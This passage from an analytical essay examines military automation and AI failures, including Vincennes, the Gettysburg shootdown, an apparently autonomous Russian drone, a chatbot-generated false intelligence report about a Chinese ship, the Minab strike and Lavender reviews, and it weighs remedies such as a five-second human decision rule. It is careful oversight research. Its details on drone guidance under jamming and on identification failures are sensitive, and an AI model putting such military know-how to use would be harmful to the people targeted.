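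The crash log shows a delay in the machine's warning and a delay in the person's attention combining within six seconds, which no public account of Patriot can show. But the case doesn't provide a takeover time for weapon crews, because the operator was watching television, which crews seldom do on duty. A single crash also can't show how often operators took over successfully.

### USS Vincennes: correct data, misread

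On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system tracks aircraft and helps match weapons with targets. The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might.

Investigators attributed this to stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously misread evidence that contradicts their expectation. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, because more trust in the data would have helped and the crew were fully occupied with the situation. About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

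Ding argues that the display made the mistake easier to make. It showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the altitude was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare readings taken at different times, sometimes with a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s and had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued strongly for a rate-of-change indicator, without success.

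Correct sensor data may also have reached the captain as a false report that the airliner was descending. According to one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a different track number, and its old number then passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received data on the American aircraft, which was descending. Alternatively, an operator may have mistaken the shrinking distance to the airliner for its altitude.

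The case is a reason not to assume that the person is the reliable part of the system. Requiring human approval for every engagement would not have saved the airliner, because people made the decision to engage it.

### USS Gettysburg: faulty equipment and little time together

Another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024. Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning aircraft for an anti-ship missile. The two aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser narrowly missed another F/A-18 about a minute later.

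TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes extensively from the Navy's investigation, which appeared in December 2025. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the people on watch did not know it was down. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been failing. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems.

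The crew also had little recent practice with the rest of the group. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it three days earlier. It was responsible for the group's air defence but had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes. Some people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored the calls or did not hear them. According to the investigation, the captain had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it.

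The investigators nevertheless called the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent", and wrong given all the information he had. The Navy had replaced him a little over a month after the shootdown. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigators considered the incident entirely avoidable.

Official summaries can change what appears to have caused an accident. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not challenge a wrong decision firmly enough. It does not mention the equipment, but officers briefing reporters said that the IFF fault affected many ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.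 Someone reading only the press release would conclude that better teamwork was the main remedy.

In both the Gettysburg and Tornado cases, the crew received no IFF signal from the aircraft and had an incomplete view of the airspace. The Gettysburg case is weaker evidence about human takeover from automation, because the public findings do not establish whether software or a person first mistook the aircraft for a missile. The findings show, however, that a captain can lose situation awareness while actively commanding in battle, without a long, dull period of monitoring beforehand.

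### The aircraft lost over Kuwait in 2026

Three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. The first official account, U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean ground-based missile batteries.

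Unnamed sources soon gave another version. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Central Command declined to comment during its investigation. Three people familiar with initial reports then told The Wall Street Journal that one F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three aircraft. TWZ repeated this account in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* but could not confirm it.

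None of these accounts is an investigator's finding. If a missile battery fired in automatic mode, the case would be closely comparable to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. If a pilot chose to fire three times, the case would mainly concern how people identify aircraft and would have little bearing on human takeover. Until investigators establish who fired and what their displays showed, the case shouldn't count as evidence about AI outside its training conditions or the difficulty of human takeover.

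### Operators, design and acquisition

Explanations of these accidents differ mainly in how far back they go. Blaming the operator places the cause in the last minutes. This explanation is strongest for Tempe, where the NTSB found that an attentive person could probably have prevented the collision or made it less severe. It is weak for the Tornado, because those who fired on it followed their rules and lacked the information that would have revealed their mistake. Courts and armed forces still tend to punish the people closest to the event. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

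In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied failures involving four of them in detail. They attribute the failures to the role that designers leave to people. They argue that engineers delegated more and more tasks to machines over decades, until operators had a role that was small but "impossibly complex". In their view, human control then became meaningless because operators could not deliberate at the machine's speed or judge its decisions. This extends Bainbridge's argument to weapons. They hold that operators need to understand the situation, how the system selects targets and where it is weak, and be able to question its decisions.

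The F/A-18 case fits their account well because the tactical director gave an order whose effect he did not understand. The Vincennes case fits less well because the crew, though they lacked situational understanding, made the decision themselves rather than deferring to a machine.

Ding traces the problem further back, to how armed forces buy software. He criticises the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements first, contractors build the system, and operators try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. On this view, the method led to both Jaffe's missing indicator and Patriot's classification errors. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was "puzzled" that Patriot's poor performance in identifying friendly aircraft had shown up in training exercises but had not been effectively fixed.

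Ding's strongest evidence concerns faults that people had found but not fixed. In 1991 a Patriot missile defense system failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The cause was a timing error that grew the longer the system's computer ran. Specialists already had a correction but had given it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Even a better crew would have had little chance of finding this fault during the attack.

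Hawley calls the Patriot fratricides "normal accidents", the sociologist Perrow's term for inevitable failures in complex systems. Ding accepts that the term partly fits the F/A-18 case, because the interference was hard to predict, but objects that the Tornado's misclassification was a known risk. The two views are closer than they seem, because engineers can know about a fault and still find it hard to predict the details of the accident it causes.

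Ding's theory is harder to test than his examples suggest. He compares three accidents with one success, the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which engineers developed with constant user feedback. But scheduling software doesn't identify targets, and he acknowledges that the success covers a single operation. A better test would compare weapons that contractors developed by each method, including weapons that had no accidents. The waterfall method also cannot explain why Patriot fired on this Tornado and not on other aircraft, since its software was the same for all of them.

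The Gettysburg case partly supports Ding's account. As he would expect, combat revealed software faults across the fleet that development had missed. But Navy officials say contractors then corrected faults quickly, which suggests a system can be easier to change after deployment than his account of the waterfall method implies.

These explanations are compatible, since a bad purchasing decision can lead to a bad display that misleads a badly trained crew. The proposed remedies differ. Hawley would put more effort into building expertise, Ding would involve operators in design much earlier, and Bode and Watts want international law to require meaningful human control. Hawley's own laboratory is also an example of how organisations can miss the problem. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers of automation in air defence, but he later found that two decades of the Army's formal human-factors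 assessments of Patriot contained no discussion of supervisory control.

### Hindsight and missing successes

After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. The board thought the evidence available at the time was enough to justify stopping it. Hawley called this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known.

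Suppose, to use invented figures, that an oddity appears in 90% of tracks in which Patriot has mistaken an aircraft for a missile, and in 10% of real missile tracks. An investigator who starts from a shootdown will probably find the oddity and may think the crew ignored an obvious warning. But if there are 49 real missiles for every mistaken aircraft, most tracks with the oddity are real missiles, and a crew that held fire whenever it saw the oddity would be right about one time in six.

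If the proportions were reversed, holding fire would almost always be right. The British board's criticism of Patriot's classification criteria is therefore sound, because planners could have used what they knew of Iraq's weapons before the war. Warnings recorded before an accident are also less open to hindsight bias. Examples include Hawley's 1992 paper and a report by congressional auditors on the testing of Aegis, which appeared three weeks after the Vincennes accident but used interviews from before it. Hawley claims only that he can predict the kinds of error that will occur, not when or how often.

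The lack of records of successful interventions is harder to overcome. Investigators examine an engagement because it killed someone. A crew that notices a wrong symbol, waits ten seconds and sees it change to friendly may leave no public record. Two fatal errors could mean that Patriot misidentified two aircraft and crews caught neither error, or that it misidentified 200 and crews caught 198, a success rate of 99%.

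Some errors may have gone unrecorded. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in 1991, and Ding reports that pilots in 2003 feared Patriot because its radars locked on to them so often. Neither source gives a count or describes how the encounters ended. A crew may have intervened, the computer may have reclassified the track, or the aircraft may have flown out of range.

The same gap makes it hard to judge the remedies. Fewer fratricides after 2003 could be due to better training, Weapon Safe or the Air Force's control over every shot. Patriot also had no chance to repeat its error in that war because it did not fire again. The Army could learn more from its exercises by recording every wrong classification and what the crew did next, even when the crew corrected the error and nothing happened.

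## Reports from wars since 2022

Armed forces have not published a full investigation of the best-known AI incidents in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The public evidence comes from journalists, anonymous officials, developers and people who have examined wreckage. These reports cover newer systems than Patriot, but they seldom include a record of what the machine detected and when.

### Maven in Ukraine

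Project Maven's models had been trained largely on Middle Eastern imagery, so engineers had to retrain them on new images of Ukraine. Most public information about this comes from Manson's reporting.

Maven is the best example from these wars of unfamiliar conditions causing errors. Engineers responded by retraining it on new local images, which would have done little if the fault had been in the cameras or the display. Running the old and retrained models on the same Ukrainian images would be a firmer test, but the published figures don't include that comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much the retraining helped.

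People could intervene because Maven leaves the decision to attack to them. However, rejecting a wrong label is easier than finding a vehicle the software missed. The publicly reported consequences of its errors are wasted time and overlooked vehicles, with no mistaken attacks.

### The drone attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believed no person had been steering it. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out their evidence.

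The drones used in these attacks carried video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six flew together on 6 July, and none transmitted radio signals. Inside a drone, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is powerful enough to run image-recognition software. Its contents were not encrypted, so experts could see stored pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

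The missing antennas and the radio silence suggest that nobody could have called the drone off. They don't show that it chose a target, because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without a link could follow a programmed route. The terrain pictures relate to navigation, and only the code is evidence of how the target was chosen. Investigators infer from the code that people sent the drone to the petrol station and left the software to pick an object there, probably the propane tanks.

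That account of what the software did on 6 July is inferred from what it could do. A log showing that the drone had detected a tank and turned towards it would be much stronger evidence, but nobody has published one. The reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, which had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed device was its product. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of the US think tank CSIS told the newspaper that, if the findings hold, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

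There is little evidence that unfamiliar conditions caused the deaths. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said developers had trained the system in virtual reality, so it may well have had trouble with real scenes that differed from simulated ones. But no evidence shows that it mistook one object for another. Local officials say that petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks were among the intended targets. Digital Trends reports that the drone failed to reach its target and exploded nearby. Poor obstacle avoidance, a navigation error or a damaged wing could have caused this. Sending an explosive drone to a petrol station is likely to kill civilians even if the drone's software works perfectly.

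If the investigators are right about the link, no human was controlling the drone. An operator watching its camera might have seen people by the pumps and turned it away, but might not have if the aim was to destroy the petrol station.

### An unverified Ukrainian claim

A month earlier, a Ukrainian drone developer had made a similar claim about his own side. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a report of 10 June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used ten "Terminator" drones to find and attack targets with no person in the loop. The developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said the drones relied on onboard AI after losing contact with their operators. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers.

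The claim is weaker than the one about Zaporizhzhia, where people other than the manufacturer examined the hardware, because a developer has a commercial interest in being known for drones that work without a link. The account also leaves out how many of the ten hit anything, which objects they passed over and whether any attacked the wrong one. It is unclear whether the crew cut the link on purpose, giving up the chance to intervene, or whether jamming had already taken that chance away and the software was a fallback.

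Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has acknowledged tests in Russian-occupied Crimea of systems that select their own targets, including fuel stores and military equipment. He said the tests had killed no civilians. His account of the tests makes Kokhanovskyy's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because it concerns other operations.

### Guidance under jamming

Both armies have a strong practical reason to put recognition software on drones, because jamming can cut the operator's radio link and block satellite navigation. Meduza reports that both sides have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of an attack, when the operator has already picked the target and the software locks on to it. The Russian V2U also uses cameras to navigate, comparing what they see with stored photographs of the ground. Ukrainian intelligence attributes this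 use of cameras to the success of Ukrainian jamming against satellite-guided weapons, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

There is some evidence that such guidance improves results considerably. Bondar estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the middle of each range, an army would need about seven drones per hit without the software and between one and two with it. This is an analyst's estimate, not a controlled trial, and drones with the software may also differ in their crews, targets and missions. Still, it would be hard to explain such a large improvement by those differences alone.

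A remote operator loses control abruptly when jamming cuts the radio link. Software that needs no link may therefore be more robust than the operator under jamming, even if it recognises vehicles less well. This complicates the usual view that machines are brittle and people adaptable. Snow, smoke or shelling could still impair the software by making the ground look different from its stored photographs. None of these accounts gives results by season or terrain.

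The inability to call off an attack also matters more as guidance improves. Suppose operators would want to stop 4 in 100 attacks in the final seconds, for instance because a civilian car has pulled up beside the target. If 15 of 100 jammed drones reach their targets, on average fewer than one makes an attack that its operator would have stopped. If 75 reach them, three do. The 4% is invented, but for any fixed share, better guidance increases the number of successful attacks that operators still want and the number they no longer want by the same factor.

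### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN, relying on anonymous sources, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The Pentagon did not respond to requests for comment.

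Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified parts for a nuclear weapons programme in the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format this finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

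Accounts differ about who discovered the error. Most credit unnamed officials. Townhall's *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* (2026) credits an analyst at Special Operations Command, but according to the other summaries, an analyst there wrote the false report. Townhall may have confused the author with the reviewer, or a second analyst may have checked the first one's work. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes that CNN's story does not explain how the error was discovered.

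Even so, the circumstances help explain why a check could succeed. Boarding a ship takes preparation, and commanders can stop it at many points before anyone climbs aboard. Delay also does little harm, because a cargo ship moving at 15 knots travels only 30 nautical miles in two hours. A Patriot crew facing what looks like a missile has neither advantage. The reviewers could also check whether the intelligence about the manifest supported the chatbot's conclusion, because that intelligence existed separately from the chatbot's interpretation of it. An operator whose only information is a symbol on a screen has no separate evidence to check.

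The check still came very late, and if the ship had been closer or the boarding party faster, the reviewers might have been too late. The report's standard format probably made it harder to doubt, because decision-makers are used to trusting such documents and the format may not show that a chatbot interpreted the evidence. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing to board. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations.

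Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may well be right, but the public accounts don't show whether the analyst had any evidence against the chatbot's answer, or whether unfamiliar input caused the mistake. Language models also invent facts about ordinary subjects, and nobody outside the government knows what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst used. The case is better evidence of how false information spreads through an organisation than of distribution shift.

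### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations mission that counted 157 deaths.

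The reports largely agree that the military used old information. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command took the coordinates from intelligence that did not show the building had become a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that investigators also found that a note from an intelligence analyst had been missed and that computer systems did not exchange data.

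Reports disagree about whether AI contributed to the deadly strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, and that Maven had recommended the site. Both accounts could be true, since relying too heavily on software is a human error. As of late October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so the claim that AI played a part rests on anonymous descriptions of the inquiry's contents.

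Even if Bloomberg's version is correct, Minab is not a clear case of a model failing on unfamiliar input. An outdated database entry describing a military building looks like any other entry, so the software would recommend the site as readily as a correct one. The closest idea from the theory is concept shift, because the building stayed where it was while its correct label changed from military to civilian. If the system used an old picture, a recent one or the analyst's note might have helped, but better image recognition would not have.

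A person probably approved the strike. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle, *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that his forces used advanced AI tools to help pick targets and that people approved the strike. The retired general David Petraeus, who was not speaking for the inquiry, also believes that a person made the final decision. A reviewer who saw only the coordinates and the old description would have had no evidence against them, however long the review lasted. Someone who had seen the note could have stopped the strike, so the chance to intervene depended mainly on whether the note reached the right person.

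Critics often connect the error with the speed of the campaign. According to The Washington Post, software generated hundreds of the coordinates for the first day's strikes. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because teams can work in parallel and planners may have prepared many of the strikes before the war. Fifty teams working around the clock, for example, would each have had 72 minutes per target. The pace makes hurried checks more likely but doesn't establish that anyone skipped a check on the school.

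### Israeli reviews of recommended targets

The best-known figure for the length of a human review comes from Gaza. An Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target from Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected members of armed groups. The magazine's 2024 investigation, based on anonymous officers' accounts, reported that the main check in that time was whether the person was a man. Keating summarises its main allegation, that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

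The Israeli military rejected this description, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently to establish that an attack would be lawful. Both accounts of the reviews could be accurate, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they say they did, but the accounts conflict directly over what Lavender does. No inquiry has published records of how long reviews lasted or how often reviewers rejected a recommendation, so the 20 seconds should not be treated as an average for the whole war.

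If the allegation is true, what the reviewers checked matters more than how long they took. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that 95 of the people wrongly marked are men. These figures are invented, apart from the 10% error rate. A check of the person's sex can catch at most the other five errors, whether it takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. To find the remaining errors, a reviewer would have to examine the intelligence behind each recommendation.

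Air defence can require a decision within seconds, but a list of names doesn't, so the military could in principle have given reviewers more time. The allegation therefore concerns how an organisation used its reviewers, and it provides little evidence of how quickly a detached operator can take over. No public evidence shows that unfamiliar conditions caused the reported errors either. Lavender's error rate could be 10% even on the kind of data its developers expected.

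### What reaches the public

A count of these cases would be misleading, because they came to light for different reasons and many others remain secret. The public knows about the Chinese ship because people familiar with the incident talked to CNN. Pentagon officials plan to withhold the Minab report until after the midterm elections in November, according to The Straits Times' sources. Three senators have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate both incidents, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that their letter relies on press reports and does not independently establish the failures.

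Warring governments, developers and officials also have reasons to present events in a particular way. Ukraine benefits if the world sees Russian drones as uncontrolled killers. A developer benefits if buyers believe his drones work without a link. An official may blame software to protect a commander, or blame people to protect a programme. Convincing fakes give governments another way to dispute evidence. The UnPopulist's *The Pentagon Under the ‘Most Transparent’ Administration Is Sitting on Its Report* (2026) reports that in July President Trump suggested images of the Minab attack might be "AI generated".

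A drone that explodes as intended destroys its own computer, so investigators learn most from those that fail to explode. If drones with better recognition are more likely to reach a target and explode, investigators will disproportionately recover computers from drones with worse recognition. Chatbots can keep a full record of a conversation, but only people with access to the right system can read it, and CNN could not establish whether the analyst had used a commercial system or a government one.

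Some AI failures go unnoticed, and others look like human error. A drone that picks the wrong building leaves the same crater as one aimed badly by its crew. A recogniser that misses a launcher produces no alert, so the army may never learn that the launcher was there. A false intelligence report that leads to no operation may stay in a database until another analyst or chatbot treats it as a source.

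The scale of use makes it likely that many such errors go unnoticed. The Pentagon said more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its platform for language models, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. Most of these prompts were probably for office work. But to use invented figures, if there were 30 million prompts and 1 in 100,000 led to a false claim in an intelligence report, there would be 300 such claims. One of CNN's sources said the error about the ship was not an isolated case, but did not say how many others there were.

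## Trials of remedies, and what the rules assume

If many errors go unnoticed in war, armed forces need ways to help people catch them, or to limit the damage when nobody does. Researchers have tried several remedies, mostly with small groups in simulators. Governments also rely on people's ability to catch errors when they write rules for autonomous weapons.

### Leaving people part of the decision

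An operator who has to work out part of the answer keeps following events, so they have less to catch up on when the machine fails. The best evidence is the two Berlin experiments in the 2014 review, in which people recovered much better when the software left the choice of action to them. Pilots who kept the decision to release a simulated weapon also responded faster in a monitoring task.

The person's task has to include examining the evidence. A pilot who only decides when to fire at a target that software has identified hasn't checked the identification. Designers could instead ask operators to classify an object before they see the machine's label. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the operator is wrong 10% of the time and the software 20% (these figures are invented). If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same object only 2% of the time. They disagree 26%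 of the time, and each disagreement marks an object that needs a closer look.

A crew under attack may not have time for that much extra looking. The operator's and the software's errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because fog can mislead both. In the submarine experiment, people who had to consider recommendations also did worse on their other tasks.

### Shifting tasks as workload changes

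In adaptive automation, software takes over tasks when the operator is overloaded and hands them back when the operator has time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the effect of returning a task to the operator in 1996. Volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system handled the engine task. They caught few of the system's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some volunteers then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and that group caught significantly more failures after the automation resumed.

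Ten minutes of manual work is a quick way to restore attention. But the volunteers in the experiment only had to notice failures, so it doesn't show how well they would have taken over a fast engagement. A battery crew tracking real missiles also can't choose a convenient time for manual work.

Taking tasks away from a busy operator carries a different risk. Fog or a new decoy can overload the operator and make the recogniser unreliable at the same time. Software that responds only to the operator's workload would then give the recogniser more work. Frequent changes can also leave a crew unsure who is doing which job. The Army aviators understood events better when they approved each change themselves, but approving changes adds work for an operator who is already overloaded.

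### Training that includes failures

A crew that has only seen its system succeed has little reason to check it. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a remedy with 24 people who used a decision aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training. This group later looked up significantly more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, but their checking was still sometimes incomplete.

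The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Trainees who meet a failure every hour may become suspicious, then relax after months of correct outputs. Instructors also can't stage failures they haven't thought of. The Army laboratory's demonstration course for Patriot crews, by contrast, aimed to teach more general skills.

In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) describes flying the US Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft, which are meant to accompany crewed fighters. Test pilots learn to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, but Search argues that operators of learned systems should judge each surprise on its merits, because the system may have found a good solution that nobody anticipated. He wants simulators to show operators how reliably the software performs each task, and he wants operators to compare the inputs they expect that day with those in the software's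 training.

Teaching operators to tolerate surprises is sensible for a patrol route but riskier for an attack, where a surprise may be the operator's only sign that the software has left its operating envelope. Operators trained this way will probably respond to that sign more slowly. Search's evidence is his own experience in flight tests, and nobody has compared crews trained in the two ways.

### Displays that show uncertainty

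Operators who know only that a system is 90% reliable can't tell which of its outputs to doubt. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested a display that helps with this. Thirty instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with a neural network that advised them on ice forming on the aircraft. Half knew only the network's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change during the flight. The pilots with the changing display stalled significantly less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

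The confidence display helps only if its figure is roughly right. The Air Force's targeting program estimated its accuracy at 90% when it was right about a quarter of the time, and showing that figure to operators would have made them less careful. An out-of-distribution detector could warn that the figure no longer applies, but it also produces false alarms. The Army aviators did worse with explanations on the screen, so a confidence display should probably be small and simple.

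A confidence percentage means less when software recommends a plan than when it labels an object. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that people can eventually verify a label such as "enemy vehicle", while an estimate of an enemy's intentions may remain disputable even after the battle. Whether a plan succeeds also doesn't prove whether it was good. Testers can check whether labels with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, but they have no comparable set of repeated cases for one commander's plan to cross a particular river. Pfaff recommends judging how well the people and software adapt together over repeated decisions. This is a reasonable aim, but he reports no trial of it.

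### Unannounced tests of crew and machine together

A crew that does well in training and software that does well in its own tests may still fail together. Evaluators can check for this by adding an unscripted event, such as a friendly aircraft that the software labels as a missile, and recording whether the crew notices and what it does. The Army's partly scripted Patriot test of 2006 came close to doing this.

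Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. This measures performance during ordinary work and gives screeners something to find. A battery on combat duty couldn't safely do the same with false tracks, because a crew might fire at one while a real aircraft was nearby. Exercises and simulators are safer, although crews there may expect false tracks.

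These tests need many events. If crews catch 90% of wrong classifications, they will catch 29 in a row about 5% of the time. Evaluators would therefore need 29 straight catches to be 95% confident that the catch rate is above 90%. To keep crews from expecting the events, evaluators might insert one every 200 hours of watch, for a total of 5,800 hours. Fifty crews could share this at 116 hours each, but the result would describe the force as a whole and might hide one very poor crew.

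The trials of these five remedies measured different things, from recovery after a failure to the number of stalls, so their results don't show which remedy works best. Most of the trials also lacked the pressure that makes takeover hard, and a crew with almost no time to decide may not benefit from any of the remedies.

### The five-second proposal

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system carries out a lethal attack. A commander could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided Congress was notified. Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI also wants the rule to make human approval the default, so that an armed force must justify removing people from the decision.

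The exemptions cover weapons for which physics limits the time available to fire. ARI's examples are Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and guns that shoot down artillery shells and mortar bombs. The five-second minimum would apply to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when there is time to wait. Commanders could always require longer.

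ARI bases the five-second figure on driving research, mainly the 2017 study by Lu, Coster and de Winter. The figure is in the middle of the range that ARI takes from this research, about three to seven seconds. Its upper limit of ten seconds comes from research on combat identification, in which position updates delayed by about that long made identification significantly worse.

The driving study is better evidence that three seconds is too short than that five is enough. Its participants watched short animated clips of a road and then reconstructed where the cars were. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20. Speed can distinguish an aircraft from a missile. The participants also knew they had to study the scene. ARI acknowledges that driving is only an analogy, which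 it uses because there is little research on weapons.

The ten-second limit has a different problem. The research doesn't show that a longer decision window would make identification worse. Old position data make identification harder because the aircraft has moved, but an operator who spends ten seconds looking at current data doesn't face that difficulty.

ARI's own account of Patriot is also in tension with the proposal. ARI argues that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, the distinction between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless because the operator can't process and override a recommendation in time. A five-second window is well within that range. ARI replies that the rule is a minimum and accepts that it might not have prevented the loss of the Tornado. Its figure of less than ten seconds for that engagement is also doubtful, since the British board found that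 the crew had about one minute.

The exemption for defence might have covered both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, because in each case the computer reported an incoming missile, and ARI's list of exempt engagements includes "other inbound intercepts". If the exemption depends on the type of target, the machine's classification determines whether people get time to question that classification. Congress could avoid this by exempting specific systems, but an exemption for Patriot would also cover its engagements with aircraft. Without an exemption, a five-second minimum would probably change little, because Patriot operators already have about 15 seconds in automatic mode.

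Congress would also have to decide what happens when several recommendations arrive together. If ten five-second windows open at once, one operator has half a second for each, and the proposal does not limit how many can open together. A delay also does not help when a drone has lost its link to the operator, unless the drone must hold its fire until someone approves.

The proposal is still reasonable for slower attacks. A five-second pause matters little when the target is a parked launcher, and a legal minimum would prevent designers from removing the pause just to save time. The minimum would guarantee an opportunity to intervene, but ARI agrees that operators also need training, a clear display and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

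### Controlling the design instead of the shot

Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, is much more sceptical of last-second intervention. He argues that an operator under fire, with no more information than the system has, can't reliably correct individual targeting decisions. He thinks people should instead decide in advance how the system weighs different errors, set the limits of its use and monitor its overall behaviour for signs of failure.

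Santoro gives the example of a white van that comes into view after intelligence has linked a threat to one. He argues that if clues such as the van's movements are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, the soldier is relying on an intuition that fear and tiredness may distort. Policy should set the acceptable risks of attacking an innocent driver and of missing a bomb, and these shouldn't vary with the person on duty.

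Planners can express such a policy as a threshold. Let p be the probability that the van is a threat, a the harm from attacking an innocent van and b the harm from sparing a dangerous one. Attacking causes less expected harm than holding fire if

p > a / (a + b).

If planners judge a wrong attack to be four times as bad as a missed threat, the system should attack only when the probability that the target is a threat is above 80%. A commander can debate that threshold with lawyers for weeks before a war, but not in the seconds before a shot.

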